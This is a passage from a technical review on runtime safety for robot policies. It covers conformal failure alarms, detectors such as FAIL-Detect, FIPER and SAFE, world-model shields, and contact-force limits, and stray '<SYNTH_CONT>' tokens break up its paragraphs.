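The alarms above use one score per run because successive moments from the same run aren't exchangeable, even if nobody changes the robot or its surroundings. In *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring*, Kotla (2026) tried to predict when a car's tyres would lose grip with a method that continually recalibrated on recent data. The prediction errors were correlated over time for all 19 drivers, which Kotla considers a plausible cause of the method's many false alarms.

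If the mix of conditions changes but nothing else does, the engineer can reweight the calibration runs. Suppose one in ten calibration failures involved a wet mug, but half of the new failures do. The engineer then gives each wet-mug failure a weight of 5 and each dry one a weight of 5/9 when setting the threshold. The engineer needs a good estimate of the new proportions, and reweighting can't help if no calibration run involved a wet mug.

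A robust version of conformal prediction instead assumes a limit on how much the change can affect the scores. If new conditions can lower the score of a failed run by at most 0.1, lowering the threshold by 0.1 restores the miss guarantee. The lower threshold causes more false alarms, and the engineer has to justify the 0.1 with something other than the old calibration runs.

### When the robot or its surroundings react

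Luo and colleagues define an unsafe situation as one that would lead to danger if nobody intervened. Until the first warning, the robot behaves as it did in the calibration runs, so the guarantee for that warning holds. If the robot then slows down, changes its grip and carries on, the rest of the run follows a different policy, so the old threshold has no guarantee for a second warning.

An alarm that stops runs also distorts the data for later calibrations. Suppose it stops 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, and the engineer recalibrates on the successes that remain. The new threshold would stop the highest-scoring 5% of those as well, so it would stop almost 10% of all the runs that would have succeeded. If the engineer keeps recalibrating this way, the tenth threshold would stop about 40% of them. Recalibrating on failures also lowers the threshold, because the remaining failures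 are those that scored too low to trigger the alarm. To avoid this, the engineer can record the alarm without acting on it in some runs where a failure would do little harm.

People near the robot may react as well. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps a safety radius around it. The radius affects how the car drives, which affects how the pedestrian walks, and the pedestrian's movements determine what radius is needed.

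Their method updates the car's plan in rounds. After each round, it measures how far pedestrians strayed from the prediction and adds a margin for their reaction to the next plan:

new radius = measured radius + *β* · (largest change in the car's control inputs)

If the measured radius is 1.2 m, *β* is 0.4 m per m/s² and the car's acceleration changes by at most 0.5 m/s², the new radius is 1.4 m. The guarantee holds with high confidence in each round, but it uses the same loose inequality as Luo and colleagues' formula, so a 5% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 600 runs per round.

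Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues demonstrated the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter. The method requires an initial radius known to be safe and a limit on how strongly the surroundings can respond to a small change in the robot's actions. There may be no useful limit if, for example, a slightly weaker grip makes a mug suddenly slip. The method also plans a fixed sequence of control inputs for each round, whereas a camera policy chooses its actions while it runs.

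Adaptive methods require no assumption about where the data come from. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) adjusts a robot's caution after each outcome to keep its average loss under control for any sequence of events. For a failure alarm with a 5% target, a simple rule of this type lowers the threshold by 0.95 steps after every missed failure and raises it by 0.05 steps after every failure caught. If the threshold is back where it started after 400 failures, the alarm missed exactly 20 of them, or 5%.

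This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so all 20 misses could happen in the first week after a change. A policy that fails in 5% of runs needs about 8,000 runs to produce 400 failures. Applying the rule also requires knowing whether each run would have failed, which nobody finds out if the alarm stops the robot.

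## Conformal failure warnings tested on manipulation policies

Calibrating an alarm on successful runs limits its false alarms whichever score it uses, but how many failures it catches depends on how well the score separates failed runs from successful ones. Researchers have based scores on unfamiliar observations, disagreement among sampled actions, the policy's internal features and the outcomes a world model predicts. These scores differ in the data and access they require.

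| Basis of the score | Failed runs needed for training? | Access to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observations | No | Usually the features from its image encoder |
| Disagreement among sampled actions | No | Many action samples for the same observation |
| Internal features | Yes | Features from inside the network |
| Predicted outcome of an action chunk | Yes | Only the proposed chunk |

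A buyer who cannot inspect the network could therefore use the predicted outcomes, and also sampled actions if the vendor allows repeated queries. The other two normally require access to the network.

### Unfamiliar observations

Policies that learn by imitation train mostly on successful demonstrations, so an observation unlike those in successful runs may be an early sign of failure. FAIL-Detect, the method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, turns this idea into a score. Its most consistent version, logpZO, trains a network to transform observations from successful runs into noise that follows a bell curve. Unfamiliar observations tend to end up farther from the centre of the curve, so logpZO uses the squared distance from the centre as its score. A conformal band calibrated on successful runs sets the alarm threshold.

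The FAIL-Detect study compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer from one arm to another. The main policy generated actions by flow matching, a method related to diffusion. It completed 1,000 runs per task under ordinary conditions and 2,000 runs in which the camera moved up by 10 cm partway through. The camera shift lowered success rates from 77–98% to 53–84%. Each band was calibrated on at least 747 successful runs.

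logpZO gave the best result in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. An engineer doesn't know in advance which score will be best, so a single score would probably do somewhat worse. The hardware tests also had at most 50 runs per setting.

On average, logpZO's warnings came well before a successful run would have ended. But the score often jumped when something visibly went wrong, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper, so those warnings detected a failure rather than predicted it. The developers also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple robot data, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

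A world model's prediction error can also measure unfamiliarity, because the model predicts badly in situations it has not seen. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, trained one model on successful runs and another on failed ones, then set a threshold for each. If only the failure model predicts a new run well, the method reports a known type of failure. If neither does, it reports an anomaly. The method was over 90% accurate on camera feeds from a remotely steered robot that inspects gauges. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot assume exchangeability, so their thresholds have no guarantee.

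### Disagreement among sampled actions

Many policies generate actions partly at random, so an engineer can query a policy several times with the same images and compare the resulting actions. STAC, a monitor described in Agia's dissertation, compares consecutive action chunks. Suppose a policy predicts a chunk of 16 actions and carries out eight before predicting the next chunk. The last eight actions of the first chunk cover the same period as the first eight of the second. If the policy is following a steady plan, these overlapping predictions should be similar.

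STAC samples many chunks each time, measures the statistical distance between the two sets of predictions and adds up the distances over the run. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful runs. A policy that consistently follows a wrong plan could still have a low total, so Agia combines STAC with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing.

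The FAIL-Detect study left STAC out of its hardware tests because sampling made it slow. With 256 samples per step, each step took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. In simulation, STAC's warnings usually came after a successful run would have finished. The study tested STAC without the vision-language model.

Römer and colleagues found a likely reason for the late warnings. Failed runs often last longer than successful ones, so a running total of scores can cross the threshold simply because more time has passed. Their method, FIPER, adds up scores only over a short window of recent steps.

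FIPER also measures disagreement by entropy instead of variance, because sampled actions can differ even when the policy isn't uncertain. Suppose ten sampled actions would take the gripper around an obstacle, five of them 10 cm to the left and five 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², although either route is fine. If the samples are instead spread evenly from 9 cm left to 9 cm right, the variance is only 33 cm², but some of them lead into the obstacle. FIPER divides the range of positions into bins and computes the entropy, which is low when the samples fall into few bins. With 2 cm bins, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, for the two clear routes and ln 10, or 2.3, for the even spread.

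The second part of FIPER uses two networks that share the policy's image encoder to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output on successful runs. A large difference between their outputs means the observation is unfamiliar.

FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores exceed their thresholds. The combined alarm can't sound more often than either score would alone, so the limit on false alarms still holds. When Römer and colleagues let either score trigger the alarm, the conformal bands caught 98% of failures instead of 72%, but interrupted 82% of successful runs instead of 16%.

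They tested diffusion and flow-matching policies on three simulated tasks and two hardware tasks (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They calibrated on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each hardware task. The table shows averages over all five tasks, with warning time given as a share of the longest permitted run.

| Score | Balanced accuracy | Average warning time |
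|---|---|---|
| FIPER, both parts | 78% | 30% |
| FIPER, action entropy only | 74% | 25% |
| FIPER, unfamiliarity only | 67% | 18% |
| logpZO | 69% | 35% |
| STAC | 68% | 42% |

FIPER's accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing the chair. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type for each method based on its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

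The 78% also comes from separate thresholds at each step, which have no guarantee for the whole run. In this test, a conformal band, which does have that guarantee, gave the same balanced accuracy but warned later, at 47% of the longest permitted run instead of 30%.

### Features inside the policy

An unfamiliar scene is a weak warning sign for a VLA, because VLAs are supposed to handle new tasks. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a detector on both successful and failed runs. They noticed that when a run was going wrong, the features in the policy's last layer moved into the same region, even in different tasks. A small network turns these features into a failure score. Training requires only a success or failure label for each run, so nobody has to mark the moment of failure.

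Gu and colleagues tested three VLAs, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, on ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with three held out of training. They also tested a reproduction of π0 on SimplerEnv, another simulator, with one of four tasks held out for each of two robots. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. The table compares the simpler of their two networks with the best competing score in each case.

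| Policy and benchmark | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Best competing score, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7% | 73.5% | 69.5%, distance to stored features |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1% | 80.4% | 85.3%, STAC |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.5% | 73.3% | 75.2%, variance of gripper commands |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 89.5% | 84.8% | 74.7%, logpZO |

SAFE averaged 78% on unseen tasks, and the best single competitor averaged 74%. Some of the other scores varied much more between policies. STAC, run here with only ten samples per step, had the highest AUC for π0-FAST but was no better than guessing for π0 on the same benchmark. It couldn't run on OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time and so produces no overlapping predictions to compare.

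SAFE added less than a millisecond per step. Drawing ten action samples instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

On a real Franka arm, Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of π0-FAST for each of 13 tasks, 780 in all, and held out three tasks at a time. SAFE again distinguished successful runs from failed ones best, though a simple method based on distance to stored features came close. An engineer using SAFE doesn't need failed runs from each new task, but 390 failures is still a lot to collect on hardware.

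The AUC uses the highest score in the whole run, including any part after the failure, so it doesn't measure how early the warning came. The simpler SAFE network adds up its outputs over time, so if failed runs last longer, part of its AUC may come from their length. Römer and colleagues found the same problem with running totals. Gu and colleagues examined timing separately by marking when a person would have seen the failure or stepped in. In simulation, SAFE could reach high accuracy early in the run, in some cases before that moment.

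### Judging an action chunk before the robot carries it out

Unlike the scores above, ReAP, the method by Liu and colleagues described at the start, predicts what the robot's next actions will do. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, use a similar prediction to decide whether the robot may carry out those actions at all.

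Their test used a Franka arm that tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was either empty or filled with rice, and the arm must not spill the rice. A diffusion policy, trained to spill, proposed chunks of 16 actions. For each chunk, the shield works as follows:

1. A world model predicts eight future frames that cover the whole chunk.
2. A failure classifier gives each predicted frame a probability of a spill.
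3. The shield takes the highest of the eight probabilities.
4. If it is below the threshold, the robot carries out the first eight actions and the policy proposes a new chunk. Otherwise, the robot stops moving.

The shield needs only the policy's proposed chunk, so the policy can be a black box. The world model was trained on 650 recorded movements, half of them with an empty bottle, and the classifier needed labelled spills.

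To calibrate the threshold, Kim and colleagues collected 50 runs in which the policy spilled rice without the shield. For each run, they recorded the highest predicted probability for the chunk that caused the spill. They wanted the shield to let through at most 12% of such chunks, so they set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 values. By the rank argument from the previous section, a new spill-causing chunk has at most a 6/51 (11.8%) chance of falling below the threshold.

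This calibration limits missed failures, whereas FAIL-Detect, FIPER and SAFE limit false alarms. Calibrating this way was feasible because spilled rice does no damage. In 50 new runs with a filled bottle, the policy spilled seven times (14%) despite the shield, which is consistent with the 12% target given so few runs. The test used the same policy, bottle and task as the calibration, so the runs should have been close to exchangeable.

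### Hazards the camera does not show

Camera images don't show whether an opaque bottle is full. Before calibration, the world model that used only camera images gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the chunks that caused a spill. Kim and colleagues trained a second model that also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper's finger. The second model made this mistake only once in 50 runs.

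Calibration compensated for the camera-only shield's poor predictions by lowering its threshold. That shield had to stop every chunk with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, compared with 24% for the shield with touch. The table shows how often each shield stopped the robot.

| Bottle | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Filled, 50 runs | 86% | 86% |
| Empty, 50 runs | 82% | 40% |

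Both shields met the target about equally well, but the camera-only shield treated full and empty bottles almost the same and prevented spills mainly by stopping the robot from pouring. The guarantee on misses doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't cover how often the shield stops a harmless movement.

Ordinary accuracy figures wouldn't have revealed it either, because a test set full of easy moments can hide errors in the moments that matter. A simple classifier could tell from a single camera image, with 99% accuracy, whether rice had already spilled. Even on short predictions over recorded runs, the model without touch did almost as well as the one with touch. The difference showed up mainly in cases where the two models disagreed, and the model with touch was right about three times as often in those cases.

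In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues used latent safety filters on a task where an ordinary camera couldn't reliably show even the current danger. The arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with a thermal camera as well as the ordinary one, but in only three with the ordinary camera alone.

They measured how much an image reveals about safety by its mutual information with the safety label. If H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about whether the state is safe and H(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing image *X*, the image removes a share of

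(H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)) / H(*Y*)

The lower bound on this share, estimated from the classifier's errors, was 22% for ordinary images and 80% for thermal ones. A classifier using ordinary images was still 87% accurate, largely because most images showed safe wax, but its balanced accuracy was only 63%.

A filter can make a bad mistake when its training images show damage too late. In one simulation, a vehicle on a hot surface looked burnt in ordinary images only after it left the hot area. The filter trained on these images kept the vehicle in the hot area, where the damage was not visible. With thermal images, the filter drove it out in time.

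One remedy is to use the extra sensor only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct thermal images from ordinary ones, then ran the filter without the thermal camera. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures and often earlier than necessary. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but training couldn't supply the temperature information missing from ordinary images. Contact force poses the same problem, because a camera may not show how hard a gripper is pressing.

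### Stated and measured error rates

Kim and colleagues' result of 14% is about as close to the 12% target as 50 runs could show. Results tend to be worse when the test conditions differ from those of the calibration runs. That probably explains why FIPER's false alarm rates were more than twice the average target, even with the thresholds backed by a proof.

FAIL-Detect's hardware tests produced the most extreme errors. The developers calibrated on ordinary runs, then tested with the towel crumpled at the start or replaced with a green one. Some scores triggered the alarm in every run, including the successful ones. The developers suggest that successful runs in the new conditions were often slow or jerky, which raised their scores. Calibrating on successful runs from the changed conditions worked better, but that requires collecting new ones for every change.

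SAFE's band has a similar limitation, because Gu and colleagues calibrated it on familiar tasks and applied it to unseen ones, where its false alarm limit is unproven. Their main comparison on unseen tasks plots balanced accuracy against warning time, which doesn't show whether the false alarm rate stayed within its target. Podolinsky and colleagues checked this for their own detector and found that it often missed its false alarm target on unseen tasks.

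In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE for changed conditions by adding runs under such conditions to its training and calibration data. They reran the policy after adding clutter or other objects to the scene, rewording the instruction, or both. They tested the result under other changes, including new objects, new lighting and different starting positions.

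They report the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of warnings that are correct. The table also includes an alarm that sounds in every run.

| Policy | Alarm in every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

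SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every case, but for π0 on the real robot, both scored below the alarm that always sounds. That alarm does well because the policy failed in about 58% of those runs, so more than half of its warnings were correct. The scores are averages over false alarm targets from 10% to 90%, many of which would be useless in practice. At strict targets, an alarm rarely sounds and misses many failures, which lowers its F1 score. The results don't support relying on SAFE on that robot, though they also don't show that it is worse than useless there.

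Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an AUC, but they calculate it only from the thresholds they tested. An alarm that always sounds gets 0% instead of the usual 50%, so their AUC figures can't be compared with those of Gu and colleagues.

Changing both the scene and the instruction helped more than changing either alone. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs with such changes also did better than one trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real runs. This could save a laboratory a lot of hardware time.

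Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes. Even if future runs matched the calibration mixture, the limit on false alarms would hold only on average. If half the successful runs came from cluttered tables, a 5% false alarm rate could mean 10% on cluttered tables and none elsewhere.

### Why a high AUC is not a guarantee

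AUC measures how well a score ranks runs, without choosing a threshold. A score with a respectable AUC can still have no good threshold. The table assumes that the scores of failed and successful runs follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold keeps the rate of one type of error, either false alarms or missed failures, at 5%.

| AUC | Failures caught at a 5% false alarm rate | False alarms at a 5% miss rate |
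|---|---|---|
| 78% | 29% | 71% |
| 90% | 57% | 43% |
| 98% | 90% | 10% |

The first row matches SAFE's average on unseen tasks, although SAFE's real scores may not follow bell curves. Achieving both few misses and few false alarms would require a much better score than any in these studies. Without one, an engineer has to accept an alarm that catches only the clearest failures.

A change in conditions can also make the threshold unsuitable without changing the AUC. Suppose the alarm sounds in 5% of successful runs, and new lighting raises the score of every run, failed or successful, by one standard deviation. The ranking of the runs stays the same, so the AUC does too, but the false alarm rate rises to 26%. If the scores rise by two standard deviations, it reaches 64%. Something similar may have happened with FAIL-Detect's crumpled and green towels.

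An engineer who moves an alarm to a new task can restore the limit on false alarms with successful runs from that task. Limiting missed failures requires failed runs, which FAIL-Detect, FIPER, SAFE and SAFECAST don't use to set their thresholds.

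## Contact and force limits

A run can help set an alarm threshold only if someone knows whether it failed. A dropped mug is obvious on video, but a mug under 25 N of force can look the same as one under 15 N, even though 25 N exceeds the 20 N limit. Force limits are also hard for methods with a dynamics model, because these mostly predict where the gripper will be, and the force on the mug depends on much more than that.

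### Why force is harder to predict than position

As long as the gripper and the mug are apart, the force between them is zero. After they touch, the simplest model treats the contact as a spring:

*F* = *k* · *x*

Here *x* is how far the gripper has pressed in and *k* is the stiffness. If *k* is 10,000 N/m, a position error of 2 mm changes the force by 20 N, which is the mug's whole limit. Against a sponge with a stiffness of 200 N/m, the same error changes the force by only 0.4 N. Agarwal's collision filter worked well with a median position error of 21 mm, but at 10,000 N/m an error of that size would change the force by 210 N.

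The stiffness in the formula includes everything that gives way, from the mug to the robot's wrist. For springs in series, the total 1/*k* is the sum of each spring's 1/*k*. Adding a soft 1,000 N/m wrist would lower the total stiffness from 10,000 to about 909 N/m, and the 2 mm error would then change the contact force by only 1.8 N. *ShapeForce* (2025) describes a soft wrist and notes that a rigid one would cause large contact forces in the same situation, which often make the held part slip. But an object's stiffness is rarely known before the robot touches it, since a ceramic mug and a paper cup can look alike to a camera.

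Contact also changes the motion abruptly. In a rigid-body model, the gripper's velocity drops to zero or reverses instantly at impact. With a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, a gripper that keeps moving at 0.1 m/s reaches 20 N within 20 ms of touching the mug. A camera that takes 20 images a second may not take another in that time. Braking from that speed at 2 m/s² takes 2.5 mm, so if the arm is too heavy for the mug to slow it noticeably, the force reaches 25 N even when the robot brakes at first touch. To stay below the 20 N limit, the gripper must arrive at less than 0.09 m/s.

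Friction adds another switch, between sticking and sliding. A contact sticks until the sideways force exceeds *μ* times the force pressing the surfaces together, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. Two fingers holding a 0.4 kg mug must each press with at least 6.5 N or so if *μ* is 0.3. If the mug is wet and *μ* falls to 0.1, each must press with at least 19.6 N to avoid dropping it, which is less than half a newton below the limit.

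Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* why contact makes safety hard to prove. The equations of motion switch between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding, and a single smooth barrier function often stops being valid at a switch. A position command can also conflict with a force limit, because a robot commanded to reach a point inside a stiff surface keeps pushing toward it.

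### What each family does with force

Reachability analysis has to follow every order in which contacts can begin, stick, slide and end. If one fingertip can be free, sticking or sliding at each of ten time steps, there are up to 59,049 sequences. With two fingertips, there are up to about 3.5 billion. Many of these are physically impossible, and a program can merge the reachable sets of different sequences, but merging adds states the robot never reaches.

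The sets also widen at impact. Suppose the gripper's distance from the mug is known only to within 2 mm. By the time a gripper starting from the farthest possible position touches the mug, one starting from the nearest may have pressed in by 2 mm. The set then covers forces from 0 to 20 N and speeds from before and after the impact. A box around these states includes one where the gripper is already 2 mm deep and still moving at full speed, so the next step is likely to raise a false alarm.

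Lasting contact is easier to handle than grasping, where the contact has to begin during the motion. The method described earlier for an arm carrying loose objects encloses the contact forces on those objects.

A more basic problem with a barrier built from distance is that it forbids the contact the task needs. In *Unifying Complementarity Constraints and Control Barrier Functions for Safe Whole-Body Robot Control*, Cabral Muchacho, Laha and colleagues (2025) apply a rule from the mathematics of contact to collision avoidance. Physical surfaces push back only when they touch, and their controller similarly corrects the robot's motion only when it would otherwise come closer than a safety distance. They prove that for simple velocity-controlled robots this gives the same actions as a barrier filter. The constraint uses clearance and doesn't limit contact force. The filters for VLAs exempt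 the object the robot has to grasp, so they don't limit the force on it either.

PAC bounds and conformal prediction can cover force without a contact model if someone measures the force in every run and uses it to label the run. In Farid and colleagues' mug experiment, the 20 N label came from a simulator. On hardware, a wrist sensor can read almost zero while the mug cracks, because the forces from two fingers squeezing it from opposite sides cancel at the wrist. Measuring the squeeze requires sensors in the fingers or an estimate from the gripper's motor.

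Errors in a simulator's contact model can make its success labels wrong. If the simulated mug has a stiffness of 5,000 N/m and the real one 10,000 N/m, pressing in by 2 mm gives 10 N in simulation and 20 N in reality. If the force limit lies between these values, the simulator labels the run a success even though the real force would exceed the limit. A PAC bound computed from thousands of such labels can therefore be correct for the simulator but not for the real mug. Pairing simulated runs with real ones, as SureSim does, could correct the error, but only if the real runs include force measurements.

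A limit may be missing from a safety specification because the method cannot express it or because its users left it out. A model that contains only positions and velocities cannot express a force limit if the stiffness is unknown, because the same position can mean 1 N or 100 N. By contrast, *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (Lawan, Han and colleagues, 2026) leaves force out of its specification even though it assumes that the robot measures the force a person exerts on it. The controller uses this measurement to yield to the person, but the barrier limits only joint positions and speeds, so the safety proof would still hold if the arm pressed too hard.

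| Method | What a force limit would require |
|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | A contact model that stays valid as contacts begin, slide and end |
| Control barrier functions | A contact model or a force sensor, and control fast enough to change the force |
| PAC bounds | The measured peak force in every run |
| Conformal prediction | The same measurements, and a score that reflects force if the alarm is to be useful |

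### Barriers on the contact force

An engineer can put the force limit directly into the barrier by choosing *h* = *F*_max − *F*. The filter then needs a prediction of how the next action will change the force. *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics* (Lee, Kim and Sloth, 2026) calculates this from a contact model.

For rigid objects, either the gap *φ* between them or the force is zero, so *F* · *φ* = 0. This rule has a sharp corner where contact begins, which causes problems for methods that use gradients. Simulators therefore often replace it with

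*F* · *φ* = *κ*

where *κ* is a small positive number. The force now grows smoothly as the objects approach each other. With *κ* = 10⁻⁴ in units of newtons times metres, a force of 0.25 N acts across a gap of 0.4 mm. A smaller *κ* is closer to real contact but makes the force change more suddenly.

Even in the smoothed model, the force isn't a linear function of the action. Lee and colleagues approximate it as linear around the proposed action, so the filter can still solve a quadratic program. If the approximation underestimates the force, the filter can accept an action whose force exceeds the limit.

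Reducing *κ* made the approximation more accurate in the box test but did not reliably improve safety, because *κ* also changes how the filtered system moves and therefore how close the surfaces get. In that test, a simulated box was pressed against a surface with a force limit of 0.25 N. Of the four values of *κ* tested, only 10⁻⁴ kept the force within the limit, while smaller and larger values let the force exceed it. In a second set of tests, with 20 values on each of four systems, a middle range of *κ* caused violations for the pressed box and for a box being tipped over. The safety margin for a pushed object rose and fell irregularly, and only for a hopping robot did it rise steadily with *κ*. An engineer therefore has to test *κ* for each task.

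Lee and colleagues do this with short simulations near the force limit. They also tighten the barrier by a margin *δ*:

predicted *h* at the next step ≥ (1 − *α*) · current *h* + *δ*

The constant *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly *h* may fall. If the approximation never underestimates the force by more than *δ*, the force in the smoothed model stays within the limit. The table shows the violation rates in simulation.

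| System | No filter | Ordinary barrier | Tightened barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pressed against a surface | 39.8% | 34.5% | 0% |
| Object pushed across a plane | 34.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Box tipped over | 5.6% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Hopping robot | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0% |

The ordinary barrier did better than these rates suggest. For the pressed box, it reduced the largest excess force from 0.053 N to 0.0002 N. But the other box was supposed to tip over, which the ordinary barrier prevented and the tightened barrier allowed. The hopping robot completed its task only with the tightened barrier.

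The zeros in the last column were observed in single simulated runs of each system. The proof requires *δ* to cover every approximation error, but Lee and colleagues set it from a sample of errors, for instance at the 90th percentile. For the pushed object, setting *δ* at the 85th percentile still left a violation rate of 2%.

For real contact, *δ* would also have to cover the difference between the smoothed and unsmoothed force. Lee and colleagues bound this difference by the mass times the possible difference in speed after contact, divided by the time step. With a mass of 1 kg and a speed difference of 0.1 m/s, the bound is 10 N for a 10 ms step, half the mug's limit. For a 1 ms step it is 100 N, and no action could satisfy the barrier. They did not test this extension, and all their experiments were in simulation.

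Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Guarding Force*, use a force sensor to correct a rough contact model. The engineer guesses the stiffness *K* and the position of the surface. The controller compares the force this guess predicts with the measured force and estimates how fast the difference is changing. For a robot pressing in one direction, the barrier limits its speed into the surface to

*v* ≤ (*l*(*F*_max − *F*) − *r*) / *K*

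where *l* is a tuning constant and *r* combines the estimated change in the difference with an allowance for estimation error.

The tests used a UR3e, a small industrial arm, which pressed on springs, sponges and combinations of the two. The guessed stiffness was 200 N/m, and the guessed surface position was 11 mm off. In the pressing tests, the force stayed within limits of 3 to 5 N, while an ordinary compliant controller exceeded them. In another test, the robot held a force of about 4 N under a limit of 9 N.

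A hard mug would be a tougher test. Suppose the limit is 5 N, the sensor reads 4 N, *l* is 10 per second, as in most of their tests, and *r* is zero. The barrier then allows a speed of 0.05 m/s. At that speed, the force on a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m would rise by 500 N per second. Their system exchanged data 50 times a second, so the force could grow by 10 N before the next reading. The proof assumes continuous control and a known bound on how fast the difference between model and reality can change. A large enough bound would cover the mug, but it would also increase *r* and could stop the robot from pressing at all.

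The barrier limits force only while the robot is in contact. It doesn't limit approach speed, so it can't prevent a hard first impact.

### Soft robots

Force limits are easier to meet when the robot or the surface is soft, because the same force allows more movement. Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues (2025) turn the force limit into a position limit in *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions*. If the surface behaves like a spring of known stiffness *k*, the robot's tip may press it in by at most *F*_max/*k*. That is 2 mm for the mug and 2 cm in their simulation, where the force limit is 0.22 N and the stiffness is 11.16 N/m. An ordinary position barrier can then enforce the limit without a force sensor.

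A test of the method used an air-driven soft arm that pushed against a flexible plastic sheet attached to a force gauge. Without the barrier, the force exceeded the limit by 21%. With three barrier settings, from permissive to strict, the highest force was 9%, 17% and almost 100% below the limit. At the strictest setting, the arm stayed below the limit because it never touched the sheet.

The method requires knowing the surface's position and stiffness in advance. It also covers only the arm's tip, and in some tests other parts of the arm touched the sheet. When Dickson and colleagues made the barrier very permissive, the robot could leave the safe region between two control updates.

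In *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions*, Wong, Stölzle and colleagues (2025) extend the limit to the whole body. They divide a simulated soft arm into polygons and give the contact force on each one its own barrier. They calculate each force from the polygon's overlap with an obstacle and the speed at which the overlap changes. Their distance formula never overestimates the gap between two polygons, so contacts aren't missed.

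One study compared three controllers on a search-and-rescue task in which a robot arm had to move through a cluttered space. The first ignored safety and produced high forces. The second avoided all contact and couldn't complete the task. The third, which limited contact force, pushed against the obstacles and got through. The tests were two-dimensional simulations with known obstacles, so they are better evidence for the benefit of permitting contact than for how accurately force could be limited on a real arm.

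### Force limits for people

Wong and colleagues take their idea of a permitted force from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on people working next to robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for robot applications, incorporates the specification's requirements.

The 2016 specification sets separate limits for different parts of the body. A robot may clamp a hand or finger with a force of at most 140 N, and the face with at most 65 N. A brief impact on a hand that can move away may reach twice the clamping limit, or 280 N. The specification also limits pressure, because a sharp edge can injure someone with a small force.

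These limits protect people, not objects. A gripper that presses on the mug with 100 N would be within the force limit for a hand but at five times the limit for the mug, so an engineer needs separate limits for the person and the object.

### Limiting energy instead of force

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) set a stricter limit of 50 N for a robot that picks small objects from a person's open palm. They trained the policy in simulation by reinforcement learning. A policy rewarded only for reaching the hand exceeded the limit in 52% of simulated runs. Adding rewards for low force, smooth motion and slowing down near the hand reduced the rate to 0.2%.

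For the real robot, they added a barrier that limits kinetic energy:

½*mv*² ≤ 0.30 J

A mass of 0.93 kg gives the gripper a speed limit of 0.80 m/s. If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter slows the motion without changing its direction. The filter needs no contact model and works with any policy.

An energy limit bounds momentum but not the rate at which it changes, which equals the force. Mulkana and colleagues use this equality to argue that the limit keeps the force below 50 N regardless of the stiffness of the hand or the shape of the object, but the force also depends on how quickly the gripper stops. At 0.80 m/s, the gripper has a momentum of about 0.75 kg·m/s. Stopping it in 15 ms takes an average force of 50 N, but stopping it in 5 ms takes 150 N.

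The stiffness of the contact determines the stopping time. If a fixed linear spring absorbs all the kinetic energy *E*, the peak force is

*F* = √(2*Ek*)

For 0.30 J, the force stays below 50 N only if the stiffness is below about 4,200 N/m.

| Stiffness | Peak force from 0.30 J |
|---|---|
| 200 N/m | 11 N |
| 1,000 N/m | 24 N |
| 4,167 N/m | 50 N |
| 10,000 N/m | 77 N |
| 75,000 N/m | 212 N |

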